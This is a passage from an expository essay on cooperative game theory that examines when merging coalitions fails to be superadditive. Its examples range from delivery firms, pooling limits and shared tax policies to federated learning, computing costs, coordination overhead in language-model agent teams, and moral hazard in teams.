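Chan also restates the classical argument for coalitions whose values depend on how outsiders are grouped. Members of a merged coalition can repeat their earlier strategies, and Chan concludes that they cannot lose as long as the outsiders' groups stay the same. The argument works if the outsiders also keep to their old plans, or if the values are guarantees. Otherwise, rivals that remain in the same groups might respond to a merger by producing more, and the old strategies would then earn less.

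The premises are sufficient for superadditivity but not necessary. A and B gain 4 a week by sharing trucks, so if joint planning cost them 3, the second premise would fail but they would still earn 1 more together than apart. When a premise fails, a merger may lose value, depending on how large the savings are.

### What "almost all" means

"Almost all" sounds like a count, as if someone had listed every possible characteristic function and found that most are superadditive. In fact, few are. Take two players and draw the three values x = v({1}), y = v({2}) and z = v({1, 2}) independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The game is superadditive if x + y ≤ z. For a given z, the points (x, y) that satisfy this form a right triangle whose two shorter sides have length z, so the probability is z²/2. Averaging over all values of z gives

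∫₀¹ z²/2 dz = 1/6.

Five out of six such games are not superadditive, and with three players almost none are. As before, a group's gain is what it earns beyond its members' total when they work alone. A three-player game is superadditive exactly when no pair's gain is negative or larger than the gain t of all three players. For a given t, the three pair gains can lie anywhere in a cube of volume t³. The grand coalition's value cannot exceed 1, so the three solo values must add up to at most 1 − t, which leaves them a region of volume (1 − t)³/6. The probability is therefore

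∫₀¹ t³(1 − t)³/6 dt = 1/840.

The grand coalition is optimal more often than the game is superadditive, because it can be optimal even when two players are worth less together than apart. But a similar calculation still puts the probability that it is optimal at only 47/5,040, or about 1 in 107.

These numbers depend heavily on how the values are drawn. If the two-player coalition's value can range from 0 to 2 while the solo values still range from 0 to 1, the probability of superadditivity rises from 1/6 to 1/2, because x + y and z are then both distributed symmetrically around 1. We can't infer much about actual cooperation from either probability, because independent draws don't account for what a coalition's members can do on their own. A pair could draw a value of 0.2 even if its members earned 0.5 each alone and could still do the same work after joining.

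The classical argument concerns how games arise. *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games* observes that theorists often present a game as an abstract object but typically derive it from a model of a social or economic situation. If players in that situation can always go back to their separate plans, the pair's value cannot be an independent draw. If z is what the pair would earn from a new joint plan, and x + y is what their separate plans earn in total, the pair can choose the larger amount. They would keep their separate plans in five cases out of six. Because the pair's value is always at least x + y, every game produced this way is superadditive.

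A game's superadditive cover assigns each coalition the highest total value its members can get by staying together or splitting into separate groups. The classical argument therefore amounts to claiming that almost every real-life game already equals its superadditive cover.

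## Rules and limits that take options away from a merged group

The first premise of the classical argument is that a merged group can still use any combination of plans that was available before the merger. A law can make this false by forbidding the group. Aumann and Dreze consider a law against coalitions of a certain size or larger, and assign every such coalition a value of minus infinity. No structure that contains a forbidden coalition can then be optimal, however much the coalition could have earned.

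Suppose a competition authority lets any two of the three delivery firms merge, but not all three. The value of the grand coalition falls from 30 to minus infinity, so the game is no longer superadditive. The best structure is now {A, B}, {C}, worth 28 a week, so the ban costs the firms 2 a week. A fine on the full merger would work like the coordinator's salary in the earlier example, and the merger would be a mistake only if the fine exceeded 2 a week.

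The effect also depends on exactly what the law forbids. If the three firms may merge but may not run one fleet for the whole city, they lose the plan worth 30 but keep their older ones. A and B can share trucks while C runs its own, so the grand coalition is worth 28. This equals the combined worth of {A, B} and {C} as separate coalitions, and the game is superadditive.

Sometimes a larger coalition can form when a smaller one cannot. *Group formation* (Demange 2005) describes communication networks in which a coalition can form only if its members are linked. If A and B each deal with C but not with each other, {A, B} has a value of minus infinity, so superadditivity fails. The grand coalition can still form and earns the most, 30, but A and B cannot threaten to leave as a pair when the firms divide that money. Aumann and Dreze argue that if an obstacle keeps a coalition from forming, the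 coalition should also be left out of the bargaining.

Some bans cannot be modeled by giving the banned coalition a value of minus infinity. Aumann and Dreze mention a law that requires some minimum number of coalitions to exist. With four firms and a minimum of three coalitions, A and B may merge if C and D stay separate, but not if C and D have merged. No single value for {A, B} fits both cases, so the analyst needs a model in which a coalition's value depends on how the outsiders are grouped.

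Aumann and Dreze add that payments between members may be illegal, restricted or costly. Suppose A earns 10 alone and B earns 8. If they share trucks they earn 22, of which customers pay 9 to A and 13 to B, so A will refuse unless B pays it at least 1. If the law forbids such payments, the firms will keep their old routes and forgo a gain of 4, but merging has not made them worse off. Merging would make them worse off if the merged firm had to collect all the revenue itself and then spend 5 on taxes and fees to pay it out, because they would keep only 17, less than the 18 they earn separately.

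### Allowances that apply once per group

Other rules permit a merger but give the merged group only one player's allowance. In a two-player example from Lee and colleagues, each player alone can take one unit of an item and earn 1. A coalition of both can also take only one unit, so it earns 1 instead of the total of 2 they would earn separately.

Lee and colleagues point to public funding programmes that cap awards per recipient, limits on how much radio spectrum one licensee may hold, and rules on airport slots, which are rights to take off or land at set times. These limits apply to the applicant rather than the activity, so two airlines that merge into one applicant may have to give up slots they were entitled to hold separately.

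Lee and colleagues model such rules with a pooling limit α, where 0 < α ≤ 1. If two or more members of a coalition can use an item, the coalition may take at most α times the sum of their individual limits. When α = 1, members pool their limits fully and the game is superadditive. With α = ½, two players with a limit of one unit each may take one unit in total.

The form of the rule affects which mergers lose value. Suppose four players can each take one unit worth 1, and α = ½. They earn a total of 4 separately, 2 as two pairs and 2 as a group of four, so forming the pairs loses value but merging them does not. If the rule instead allowed one unit per group of any size, like the single grant in the earlier example, merging the pairs would lose value too.

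A merger can still be worthwhile if the pooled budget covers a project that neither member could afford alone. Suppose two towns have budgets of 5 each, and each can carry out one small project that costs 2 and earns 2. Separately, they earn 4 in total. A large project costs 6, which is more than either town has. With α = ½, the merged towns may carry out only one small project, but they can also afford the large one. They should merge if the large project earns 5, which brings their total to 7, but not if it earns 1, which brings it to only 3.

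The pooling limit does not affect items that only one member can use. A coastal town with a harbour grant and an inland town with a forestry grant would keep both grants after merging if neither town qualifies for the other's.

### Prizes that count once per coalition

In a weighted voting game, each player has a weight, and a coalition is worth 1 if its total weight reaches a quota and 0 otherwise. Aziz and de Keijzer (2011), in *Complexity of coalition structure generation*, value a division of the players into coalitions by the number of winning coalitions it contains. Take four voters of weight 1 and a quota of 2. Any two voters win, so two pairs are worth 2 in total. The grand coalition has twice the weight it needs but counts as only one winning coalition, so it is worth 1.

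In *Coalition Structures in Weighted Voting Games*, Elkind, Chalkiadakis and Jennings consider groups that work on different tasks at the same time. The word "voting" is a little misleading here, since a parliament would not usually pass two conflicting budgets. If each task needs two workers, four workers can complete two tasks by splitting into pairs. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (2009) likewise gives the example of players who accomplish more tasks by splitting into several teams.

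If the rules let four workers in one coalition split into two teams and be paid for both tasks, the grand coalition is worth 2 and the game is superadditive. It fails to be superadditive only if a coalition can collect at most one prize, for example because a client gives each contractor only one job.

If the quota is more than half the total weight, as in ordinary majority voting, two separate coalitions can never both win, so the game is superadditive. A game with a lower quota can also be superadditive. For example, if three voters each have weight 3 and the quota is 4, the quota is less than half the total weight of 9, but two separate coalitions still can't both win because each would need two voters.

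Whether a game is superadditive can depend on how its rules count output. Aziz and de Keijzer prove that the grand coalition is optimal in network flow games, where players own links, such as pipes, and a coalition is worth the largest flow it can carry from a source to a destination. Two players who each own a separate pipe with a capacity of 5 can carry 10 together by using both. But if a coalition is instead worth 1 when it can carry at least 5 and 0 otherwise, then with the same pipes each player is worth 1 alone, for a total of 2, while the two together are worth only 1.

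### One policy for everyone

A merged group may also have to treat all its members alike. Suppose two towns want service levels of 2 and 6, and each loses the square of the distance between the level it gets and the level it wants. If they stay separate, each town chooses its own level and loses nothing. If they merge and must share one level, the best choice is 4, and each town loses 2² = 4, for a total of 8. The merger leaves them no worse off in total only if it saves at least 8 in other ways, such as by running one office instead of two.

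Two towns that want levels a and b lose a total of (a − b)²/2 when they share the best common level. Towns that want 2 and 3 lose only 0.5, so a small saving justifies their merger. The loss also depends on who chooses the level. Towns that want 2 and 6 lose 8 at the best common level, but if the first town has more voters and sets the level at 2, the second town loses 16, and the merger has to save twice as much.

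If the merged council may provide level 2 in one town and level 6 in the other, it can keep the old plans. Even if the savings require a common level, the council can weigh them against the loss of 8 and choose the better policy, so the merger never loses value.

Tricaud, in *Better Alone?*, studied French municipalities that had resisted joining an intermunicipal community until the law forced them to. Urban municipalities in high demand lost power over housing rules, and construction there increased sharply. Rural municipalities lost public service facilities, so their residents had to travel further. Tricaud did not find these effects in municipalities that had joined voluntarily, as one would expect if towns choose to join when a common policy suits them. The losses alone do not show that integration reduced total value, because they leave out gains to others, such as the people who moved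 into the new housing.

Guesnerie and Oddou's *Second best taxation as a game* (1981) studies the taxes that finance local public goods as a cooperative game that need not be superadditive. "Second best" means the best result available when a government cannot set the ideal tax for each person. Demange explains that superadditivity can fail even if larger groups produce more cheaply, because people differ and governments usually cannot charge them personalised prices or taxes.

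Demange illustrates this with two groups that share the cost of a public good. As a simple numerical example, suppose each group has 36 people and everyone in a community pays the same tax r. The community spends the total, y, on a service that all its members can use. Each person's satisfaction is 2√y − θr, where θ measures how much that person minds paying. In the first group θ is 1, and in the second it is 6.

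| Arrangement | Satisfaction in first group | Satisfaction in second group |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, with taxes of 36 and 1 | 36 | 6 |
| Merged, with a tax of 1 | 16.0 | 11.0 |
| Merged, with a tax of 6 | 35.6 | 5.6 |
| Merged, with a tax of 36 | 65.8 | −114.2 |

No single tax makes both groups at least as well off as before the merger. The first group gains only if the tax is above about 6.2, and the second only if it is below about 5.8. If the merged community could keep taxing the groups at 36 and 1, satisfaction would rise to about 37 in the first group and 67 in the second, because twice as many people would pay for a service that everyone can use.

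With groups of equal size and this formula, a mutually acceptable tax exists unless one group's dislike of paying is more than about 5.8 times the other's. Even when such a tax exists, the community may not choose it. Suppose 37 people have θ = 1 and 36 have θ = 3. Any tax from 7 to 23 would benefit both groups, but under majority rule the first group would choose its favourite tax, 73. Satisfaction in the second group would fall from 12 to −73. Demange gives this as a second way for a merger to fail, since the voting rule may not select an improvement for everyone even when one exists.

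Demange also reports a test that Guesnerie and Oddou published in 1988. The population is divided into two groups, and one person from each chooses any policy that their own group could carry out. The test is passed if, whatever they choose, the whole population could carry out a common policy that both people like at least as well. If one all-inclusive community is at least as good for everyone as any division, it passes this test for every division and every pair of people. The converse holds when the policy is a single number, such as one tax rate, but not always when several policies must be set at once.

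### One statistical model for everyone

Hospitals face a similar choice when they measure how well a procedure works. In federated learning, they keep patient records private but combine their separate estimates. *Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) analyses when such players should form a group. Combining estimates reduces random error because it uses more data, but it also introduces bias because the procedure may work differently on other hospitals' patients.

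In their main example, individual measurements vary around a hospital's true average with a variance of 10, and the true averages vary between hospitals with a variance of 1. If M hospitals with n samples each adopt one shared estimate, the expected squared error of each is

10/(Mn) + (M − 1)/M.

The first term is random error, which falls as hospitals join, and the second is bias, which rises. Sharing reduces the total error if each hospital has fewer than 10 samples and increases it if each has more. The table lists the errors for hospitals a, b and c, in that order.

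| Samples | All separate | {a, b}, {c} | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 |
| 25, 25, 25 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
| 5, 5, 25 | 2, 2, 0.4 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.4 | 1.55, 1.55, 0.41 |

With 5 samples each, the grand coalition has the smallest total error. With 25 each, the hospitals should work alone, because sharing an estimate doubles their errors. In the last row, the two small hospitals should share an estimate and leave out the large one.

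Donahue and Kleinberg (2021), in *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, prove that when the grand coalition shares a single model, its average error can exceed that of the best grouping by any factor. In one example, three hospitals with 1,000 samples each have errors of 0.01 when they train separately and about 0.67 when they share a model. The paper also gives a way to find the best grouping when each player's error is weighted by its sample size. The method starts with the smallest player and adds the others in order of size, stopping at the first one whose own error would rise if it joined. This works because a player working alone gains by joining a group exactly when the move also reduces the total error.

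Superadditivity returns if each hospital can choose its own weight for every other hospital's estimate, because a hospital in a larger group can then give the newcomers a weight of 0 and reproduce its earlier estimate. Donahue and Kleinberg use this argument to prove that the grand coalition is best for every player in this case.

A more limited choice may not preserve the options that members had in a smaller group. Suppose each hospital can only mix its own estimate with the group's shared one. Donahue and Kleinberg consider three hospitals with 30 samples each and a fourth with 300. Each small hospital has an error of 0.333 alone, 0.278 in a group of three and 0.280 when the large hospital joins. All four do better together than alone, but the small hospitals do slightly worse than they did as a trio. Each can still ignore the shared estimate and use its own, but none can go back to the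 trio's estimate, because the shared one now includes the large hospital's data. If they can choose a separate weight for each hospital, their error in the group of four falls to 0.269.

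## The cost of coordinating and of finding a joint plan

The second premise of the classical argument is that coordinating and choosing a plan are free. For example, hospitals that can weight each other's estimates however they like lose nothing by joining a larger group, but only if working out the weights is free. Sandholm and colleagues give three reasons why coordinating and planning often aren't free: members have to communicate, the merged group may face a harder planning problem than its parts did, and a large group that is short of time may not finish its messages and calculations before it has to act. As with the delivery firms' coordinator, a merger is a mistake only when these costs exceed what it saves.

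### Six players who have to keep each other informed

Suppose six players can each earn 20. Every coalition pays a fixed cost of 12, say for an office, and so does a player who works alone. Each pair of players in the same coalition also spends c on keeping each other informed. A coalition S with s members contains s(s − 1)/2 pairs, so its value is

v(S) = 20s − 12 − c·s(s − 1)/2.

| Coalition structure | Total value | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 5 | c = 13 |
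|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group of six | 108 − 15c | 93 | 78 | 33 | −87 |
| Two groups of three | 96 − 6c | 90 | 84 | 66 | 18 |
| Three pairs | 84 − 3c | 81 | 78 | 69 | 45 |
| Six single players | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |

The grand coalition is best when c is below 4/3. Two groups of three are best from 4/3 to 4, three groups of two from 4 to 12, and single players above 12. Uneven divisions never beat the best of these four. For example, groups of four and two need two offices, as two groups of three do, but contain seven pairs of players instead of six.

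Merging a group of s players with a group of t closes one office, which saves 12, and creates st new pairs of players, each of which costs c in communication. At c = 2, two single players who merge spend 2 on communication to save 12. Two groups of three spend 18 to save the same amount, so they lose 6 by merging.

The best group size does not grow with the number of players. At c = 2, the cost per member is 6 in a group of three or four, and higher in a group of any other size. Twelve players should therefore form four groups of three or three groups of four. In a single group, the cost would be 12 each, the same as if they all worked alone.

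Much of this depends on the assumption that every pair has to talk. If one member coordinates and the others report only to that person, a group of s players needs s − 1 links. Any merger then adds one link and saves one office, so the grand coalition is optimal for every c up to 12. At c = 2 it earns 98. However, the formula leaves out the time the coordinator would need to deal with five colleagues.

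### When computing has a price

Delivery firms that merge their fleets also need new routes. *Coalition Formation Among Bounded Rational Agents* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1995) models players who must pay for the computing that such planning takes. A longer search gives a coalition a better plan but costs more, so the coalition does better to stop before it finds the best one.

The model describes each coalition's algorithm by a performance profile, K_S(r), which is the operating cost of the plan that coalition S has found after computing for a time r. If a unit of computing costs p, the value of S is

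v(S) = −min over r of [K_S(r) + p·r].

The minus sign turns costs into values, and any fixed revenue can be added. When computing is free, the formula gives the usual characteristic function, based on the best possible plan, and it still gives one number per coalition when computing has a cost. Sandholm and colleagues therefore let a coalition's value represent either the best solution or the best one the coalition can reach with limited or costly computing.

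Suppose two dispatch centres can each find routes that cost 50 + 1/r after r hours of computing, and that their joint routes would cost 90 + 16/r if they merged. With unlimited computing, the merger saves 10, because the joint routes cost 90 instead of 50 + 50. But the joint problem is harder, so after an hour the joint plan still costs 16 more than the best joint plan, while each centre's own plan costs only 1 more than its best.

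Each coalition computes until a further minute would cost more than it saves. A single centre stops after 1/√p hours and pays 50 + 2√p, including computing. The merged centres stop after 4/√p hours and pay 90 + 8√p.

| Price of an hour of computing | Total cost of separate centres | Total cost of merged centres |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 1 | 104 | 98 |
| 4 | 108 | 106 |
| 6.25 | 110 | 110 |
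| 9 | 112 | 114 |

This game is superadditive as long as an hour of computing costs no more than 6.25. At 9 an hour, each separate centre computes for 20 minutes, which costs 3, and finds routes that cost 53, so the two centres spend 112 in total. The merged centres compute for 80 minutes, which costs 12, and find routes that cost 102, for a total of 114. Merging saves 4 on routes but adds 6 to the cost of computing.

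Whether the centres should merge depends on the algorithm as well as the price of computing. If a better algorithm brought the cost of the joint routes down to 90 + 4/r, the merged centres would pay 90 + 4√p and save 10 at every price. Sandholm and Lesser concluded that the performance profiles and the price of computing both significantly affect which structure is best and whether it is stable.

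A deadline can have the same effect even when computing is free. Suppose the trucks leave in half an hour. With the original algorithm, the separate centres find routes that cost 52 each, or 104 together. The merged centres find routes that cost 122 if they use one computer, and 106 if they use both and can split the search perfectly. With two computers, they need at least 36 minutes to find a joint plan that costs less than the separate ones.

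### Five dispatch centres in Finland

Sandholm and Lesser also tested their theory on vehicle routing with real data. They found the best structure for every set of three, four or five dispatch centres, with and without a limit on route length. With all five centres, the best structure joined centres 2 and 5 and left the other three on their own, whether or not the limit applied. In some smaller sets, the best structure depended on the price of computing. For centres 1, 2 and 3, it was either a full merger or complete separation.

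The full merger did worse because the joint problem was too large to solve well with reasonable effort. With perfect planning it could not have done worse, since the five merged centres could always have kept their old routes.

Centres can also cooperate without solving the joint problem of planning all their routes at once. Sandholm (1993) built a system in which centres trade individual deliveries. A centre announces a delivery and the most it would pay another centre to take it over, the others bid, and the lowest bidder gets the job. In a test on a week of vehicle and delivery data from five centres around Finland, three owned by one company and two by another, the trades cut transport costs considerably in a reasonable time.

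The system also ran into several practical costs of communicating:

- Some centres received announcements faster than they could process them. Each bid that was still open made the next announcement slower to evaluate, because the centre had to check that it could carry out all the deliveries it might win. Sandholm's remedy was to ignore announcements older than a set limit.
- Exact prices took too long to compute, so the centres used estimates. With several bids open at once, a centre sometimes had to accept a delivery that raised its own costs. When Sandholm allowed each centre only one open announcement and one open bid, costs fell steadily, but they took more rounds of trading to fall as far.
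- Trading one delivery at a time misses some good exchanges. If two parcels go to the same remote village, giving away one of them saves little because the truck has to go there anyway. Giving away both saves the trip. Centres can offer parcels in bundles, but then they have to decide which bundles to offer.

Trading thus replaced one large planning problem with many small ones, at the price of more messages and some missed savings.

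### How large the savings from shared delivery are

Coordination would have to be expensive to cancel out the reported gains from shared delivery. *Coalitional Bargaining via Reinforcement Learning* (Mak, Xu and colleagues, 2023) cites figures showing that lorries in the UK use only 61% of their weight capacity and drive 30% of their distance empty. It also reports that earlier research found savings of around 20–30% of costs. If a merger saves 20%, it loses value only when coordination costs more than a fifth of the firms' previous transport costs.

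Yet few companies share deliveries. One reason, according to Mak and colleagues, is that the gains are hard to divide fairly among many companies. Coordination could also cost more than the models allow for, but we cannot infer its cost from low take-up, because either reason could explain it.

The companies also have planning to do before they merge, because each possible coalition has its own routing problem to solve. Mak and colleagues tried to avoid most of this work by training software to bargain on behalf of three delivery companies, using the locations of depots and customers instead of a table of coalition values. The software proposed the best partners for the company making the proposal 79% of the time, assuming partners share their gains equally. Its proposals fell short of the best by 4.2% on average, and it cut running time by 62%. As in Sandholm and Lesser's model, the companies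 accept a somewhat worse result in return for less computing. Mak and colleagues assume that the game is superadditive, so their results cover the difficulty of choosing partners but not of working with them.

### Measurements on teams of language models

Coordination is easier to measure in software than among companies. Developers often set several copies of a large language model, a program that reads and writes text, to work on one task as "agents" that exchange messages. They measure the computing in tokens, which are short pieces of text. If a team and a single agent get the same number of tokens, the team has fewer left for the task because it uses some on messages.

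*PACE* (2026) gives a formula for this effect. If K agents share a budget of B tokens over T rounds of discussion, each has on average

(B − total overhead)/(K × T)

tokens to reason with in each round, or none if the overhead uses up the budget. The overhead consists of instructions, role descriptions and copies of earlier messages. Suppose the budget is 12,000 tokens. A single agent with an overhead of 1,000 has 11,000 left for its answer. Four agents with an overhead of 1,500 each have 6,000 left between them, and over three rounds that comes to 500 per agent per round. A long chain of reasoning might not fit into 500 tokens, even though the team as a whole has many more.

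Repeated messages can account for much of a team's token use. *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports that teams of five agents reviewing computer code used 42,000–71,000 tokens per run. Between 29% and 38% of these were redundant, meaning that agents read the text but did not act on it. If every agent reads everything the others write, total reading grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, much like the cost of informing every pair in the six-player example.

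*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single agents with five kinds of team at equal budgets of reasoning tokens. The questions came from two collections and required combining several facts. Across three families of models, single agents did as well as the teams or better, except when a model used the text it was given poorly enough. The paper concludes that many of the advantages reported for teams come from the extra computing they use.

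*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reviews controlled studies and finds that teams of language models tend to help when a task splits into parts that agents can do in parallel, or when the material is too long for one agent. They can do worse when each step depends on the one before, because of communication overhead and coordination errors.

Training can also make a team communicate less. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) trained agents with a penalty for coordination overhead. With equal limits on calls and context, the trained team wrote code that passed 74.6% of its tests, more than either a single model or an ordinary two-agent team. It also used 20–35% fewer message turns and about 18–22% fewer tokens. Some of its advantage may come from the training rather than from having several agents,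 but the result shows that a team need not do worse than a single model under equal limits.

All these comparisons test whether one agent or several make better use of the same budget. Superadditivity is a slightly different condition, that agents achieve at least as much together as they would apart. A team could do worse than a single agent with a large budget and still do better than its own members would working separately with small budgets.

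Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the loss from coordination more directly in *The Collaboration Tax*. They chose 32 puzzles that a single model could usually solve, such as finding a path through a maze. They gave two copies of the model half of the information each, so that neither could find the answer alone. The "collaboration tax" is the score of one model with all the information minus the score of the pair. For example, if a model scores 0.9 alone and 0.6 as a pair, the tax is 0.3, or a third of its solo score.

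Working in pairs lowered scores most on spatial puzzles for all eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The weakest models lost about half their solo score. More capable models lost less, so newer ones may well lose less still. A pair could exchange up to 50 rounds of messages, while a single model got one chance to revise its answer, so a tight budget does not explain the loss.

Sun and colleagues traced the failures to four habits: agents stated facts that neither had been given, did not ask their partner for missing facts, settled on an answer without combining what both knew, or accepted the partner's answer without checking it. Adding one instruction against each habit removed a substantial part of the tax. A group can therefore reduce at least some of the cost of coordinating by changing how its members work together.

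Sun and colleagues describe a positive tax as a failure of "max-superadditivity", the condition that a pair should do at least as well as its better member alone. But in this comparison the member working alone has all the information, while each agent in the experiment had only half and could not work out the answer from that. Two such agents still gain by cooperating. The tax measures how much of the possible gain they lose in coordinating, and it does not imply that they would do better apart.

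### The reply that a group need not coordinate

A defender of the classical argument can accept all these costs and still deny that merging loses value, because a merged group doesn't have to coordinate. When computing costs 9 an hour, the two dispatch centres can merge but keep planning their routes separately, at a total cost of 112 instead of 114. When informing each pair costs 2, the six players can form one group, split into two teams of three that never talk to each other, and earn at least 84. If both teams can use the same office, they save another 12 and earn 96, more than they could in any separate groups.

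The reply is right about what such groups can earn but weak on what counts as a coalition. Sandholm and colleagues define coalitions as groups whose players coordinate their activities with each other but not with players in other groups. By that definition, two teams of three that never talk are two coalitions, even if all six players have signed the same contract, so the defender is mistaken in calling this structure a grand coalition.

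Under the defender's definition, a group's value is its value in the superadditive cover, so the grand coalition is optimal in every game. But the players still have to decide who should coordinate with whom, and they have as many options as before. Six players can divide themselves in 203 ways, ten of which consist of two groups of three. If all six players are alike, the ten are equally good. If some share customers or suppliers, the choice among the ten matters, and knowing that the grand coalition is optimal does not help the players make it.

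Choosing how to organise a merged group can itself be costly. Suppose the six players work as two separate teams of three and earn 84 in total. They merge, keep both offices, and spend 5 on studying how to organise themselves. They find that the existing teams were best, so they are left with 79. They could have avoided the loss by agreeing beforehand to keep those teams, but then the merger would have changed nothing about how they work.

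The right definition of a coalition depends on what the analyst wants to know. A competition authority may care most about who has signed a joint contract, since the members could start to coordinate their prices later. A dispatcher deciding which trucks to route together has to count coalitions by who actually coordinates, so the table of values should include the costs of talking and planning.

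## How merging changes the effort of members, and the case of the firm

A merged group may lose value because its members work less hard than before, even if every old plan remains open to it and coordination uses no resources. The third premise of the classical argument excludes this possibility: members carry out a plan as they would have apart. Aumann and Dreze question this premise with the example of two independent farmers who merge and share the proceeds. Both might work with less care and energy, and the joint farm might then produce less than the separate farms did, even if it divides the labour better.

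### Two farmers who share a harvest

Suppose a farmer who puts in effort e grows a crop worth e, but loses the equivalent of e²/2 through tiredness and lost time. A farmer who keeps the whole crop maximises e − e²/2 by choosing e = 1, which leaves a surplus of ½. Two farmers working separately have a total surplus of 1.

If they merge and each take half of the pooled crop, farmer 1 receives (e₁ + e₂)/2 but still bears the whole cost of e₁²/2. An extra unit of effort now brings farmer 1 only half a unit of crop, so farmer 1 stops at e₁ = ½, and farmer 2 does the same. They grow a crop worth 1 at a cost of ⅛ each, and their total surplus falls to ¾.

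Both farmers would prefer that they each keep working at 1, which would give them ½ each instead of ⅜. But if one farmer works at 1, the other can cut back to ½ and get ⅝. Unequal shares lower the total surplus further. If farmer 1 takes three-quarters of the crop, the farmers choose efforts of ¾ and ¼, and the total surplus is 0.69, compared with 0.75 under equal shares.

Farmers usually merge because they expect to gain something, such as the use of a bigger tractor. Suppose the merger multiplies the crop from any given effort by g. Each farmer then chooses e = g/2, the crop is worth g², and the cost of effort is g²/4 in total. The surplus is ¾g², so merging pays only if

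g ≥ √(4/3) ≈ 1.155.

The merger has to raise productivity by about 15.5% to make up for the lost effort. The table compares this with what the merged farmers could achieve if both chose the effort that is best for the pair, e = g.

| Productivity multiplier g | Separate farms | Merged, best effort | Merged, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.21 | 0.91 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.44 | 1.08 |
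| 1.3 | 1 | 1.69 | 1.27 |

At g = 1.1, the merger would be worth making if the farmers kept up their effort, but with equal shares it loses 0.09.

With n farmers, each receives only 1/n of any extra crop and chooses e = g/n. The total surplus is g²(1 − 1/(2n)), compared with n/2 if they all work separately, so a full merger beats complete separation only if

g ≥ n/√(2n − 1).

The threshold is 1.34 for three farmers, 1.67 for five and 2.29 for ten. A tractor that any group can use, and that multiplies the crop by 1.2 whatever the group's size, would justify merging two farmers but not three. Four farmers would earn 2 separately, 2.16 as two pairs and only 1.26 as a single group.

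The loss disappears if the farmers can tell who grew what, because each can then keep their own crop and will choose the best effort. They can tell easily if they work separate fields, but not if they plough, sow and harvest the same field together.

### Why changing the shares does not help

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied pay schemes for groups in which nobody can observe individual effort. The farmers might, for example, keep equal shares when the harvest is good and cut each other's pay sharply when it is poor. Holmstrom showed that if the members always divide exactly what they produce, no way of dividing it makes the best effort an equilibrium.

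In the farmers' example with g = 1, suppose both work at 1 and farmer 1 considers cutting back to 0.9. This would reduce his cost of effort from 0.5 to 0.405, so his pay has to fall by at least 0.095 to deter him. The harvest would also be 1.9 if farmer 2 had slacked instead, so farmer 2's pay has to fall by at least 0.095 too. The two deductions come to at least 0.19, but the harvest has shrunk by only 0.1, and because the farmers have agreed to pay out all of it, their total pay can fall by only 0.1.

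Border's (2004) lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*, give a full proof for two or more members and any sharing rule, including rules that make pay jump at some level of output. Near the best effort, a member who reduces output slightly saves effort worth almost exactly the lost output. So deterring all n members requires total deductions of about n times the lost output. The proof assumes that output rises smoothly with each member's effort, with no increasing returns.

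Different technology can therefore remove the problem. *The O-ring theory* finds that in some cases where one worker's failure can spoil the whole product, nobody can free-ride, because the others' work cannot make up for a shirker's. Suppose one farmer drives and the other loads, so that the crop is worth twice the smaller of their efforts. With equal shares, a farmer who cuts back by 0.1 loses 0.1 of income, just as a separate farmer would. Both can therefore keep working at 1, and the merger loses no output. But if each expects the other to work at only ½, neither has a reason to work harder.

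The farmers can also restore full effort by agreeing to give up part of a poor harvest. Suppose they set a target of 2 and agree that each gets 1 if they reach it and nothing if they miss it. If one works at 1, the other can do the same and end up with ½, or slack and end up with 0 at best. In equilibrium they reach the target, so they never have to give anything up.

But this threat is hard to believe, because after a harvest of 1.9 both farmers would rather divide the crop than throw it away. Holmstrom's solution is to bring in an outside principal, who runs a scheme that doesn't pay out everything the members produce. He suggests that this gives firms whose owners and workers are partly separate an advantage over partnerships. An owner who grows nothing can thus add value to the farmers' coalition. However, the owner now profits if the farmers miss the target, and one hailstorm could cost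 both farmers their pay.

The result changes when team members dislike risk. According to Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, paying out less than the team produces does not always secure the best effort from such members. But the team can sometimes secure it without giving any money away, by using what Rasmusen calls a "massacre" contract. If output is low, the contract punishes all members but one, and the fines stay within the team. This can work because members who dislike risk fear being punished more than the average payoff alone would justify.

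### When a group gains despite working less

A merger can be profitable even if it reduces members' effort. Axtell (2002), in *Non-Cooperative Dynamics of Multi-Agent Teams*, models groups with increasing returns, where doubling everyone's contribution more than doubles output. In one version, output is proportional to the square of the total contribution. Suppose each member has 100 units of time, values income and free time equally, and receives pay in proportion to the time contributed. Axtell's formulas then give a contribution of 66.7 units for someone who works alone and 52.4 for each member of a group of ten. Members contribute less because part of the benefit of any extra time they contribute goes to the other nine. They would all be better off if everyone contributed 66.7, but each would then gain by contributing less.

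Even so, each member of the group earns more than six times as much as someone working alone. If ten members instead split the output equally, each would contribute only 16.7 and earn less than someone working alone, although they would have far more free time. Axtell also considers pay that is partly proportional and partly equal, and finds that free riding then keeps growing with group size.

### Experiments on effort in groups

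Lost effort is hard to tell apart from poor coordination because both reduce a group's output. The engineer Max Ringelmann faced this problem in early rope-pulling experiments. Simply Psychology's *Social Loafing in Psychology* reports that eight people pulled with a force of 392, although their individual pulls added up to 800. Ringelmann thought the group lost force mainly because its members did not all pull at the same moment, but he also suspected that each man trusted his neighbour to do the work.

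Ingham et al. (1974) repeated the experiment with better equipment and then designed a second study to separate the two causes. They blindfolded participants and told them others were pulling behind them, when each was pulling alone. Participants had nobody to coordinate with, yet they still pulled less hard than when they knew they were alone.

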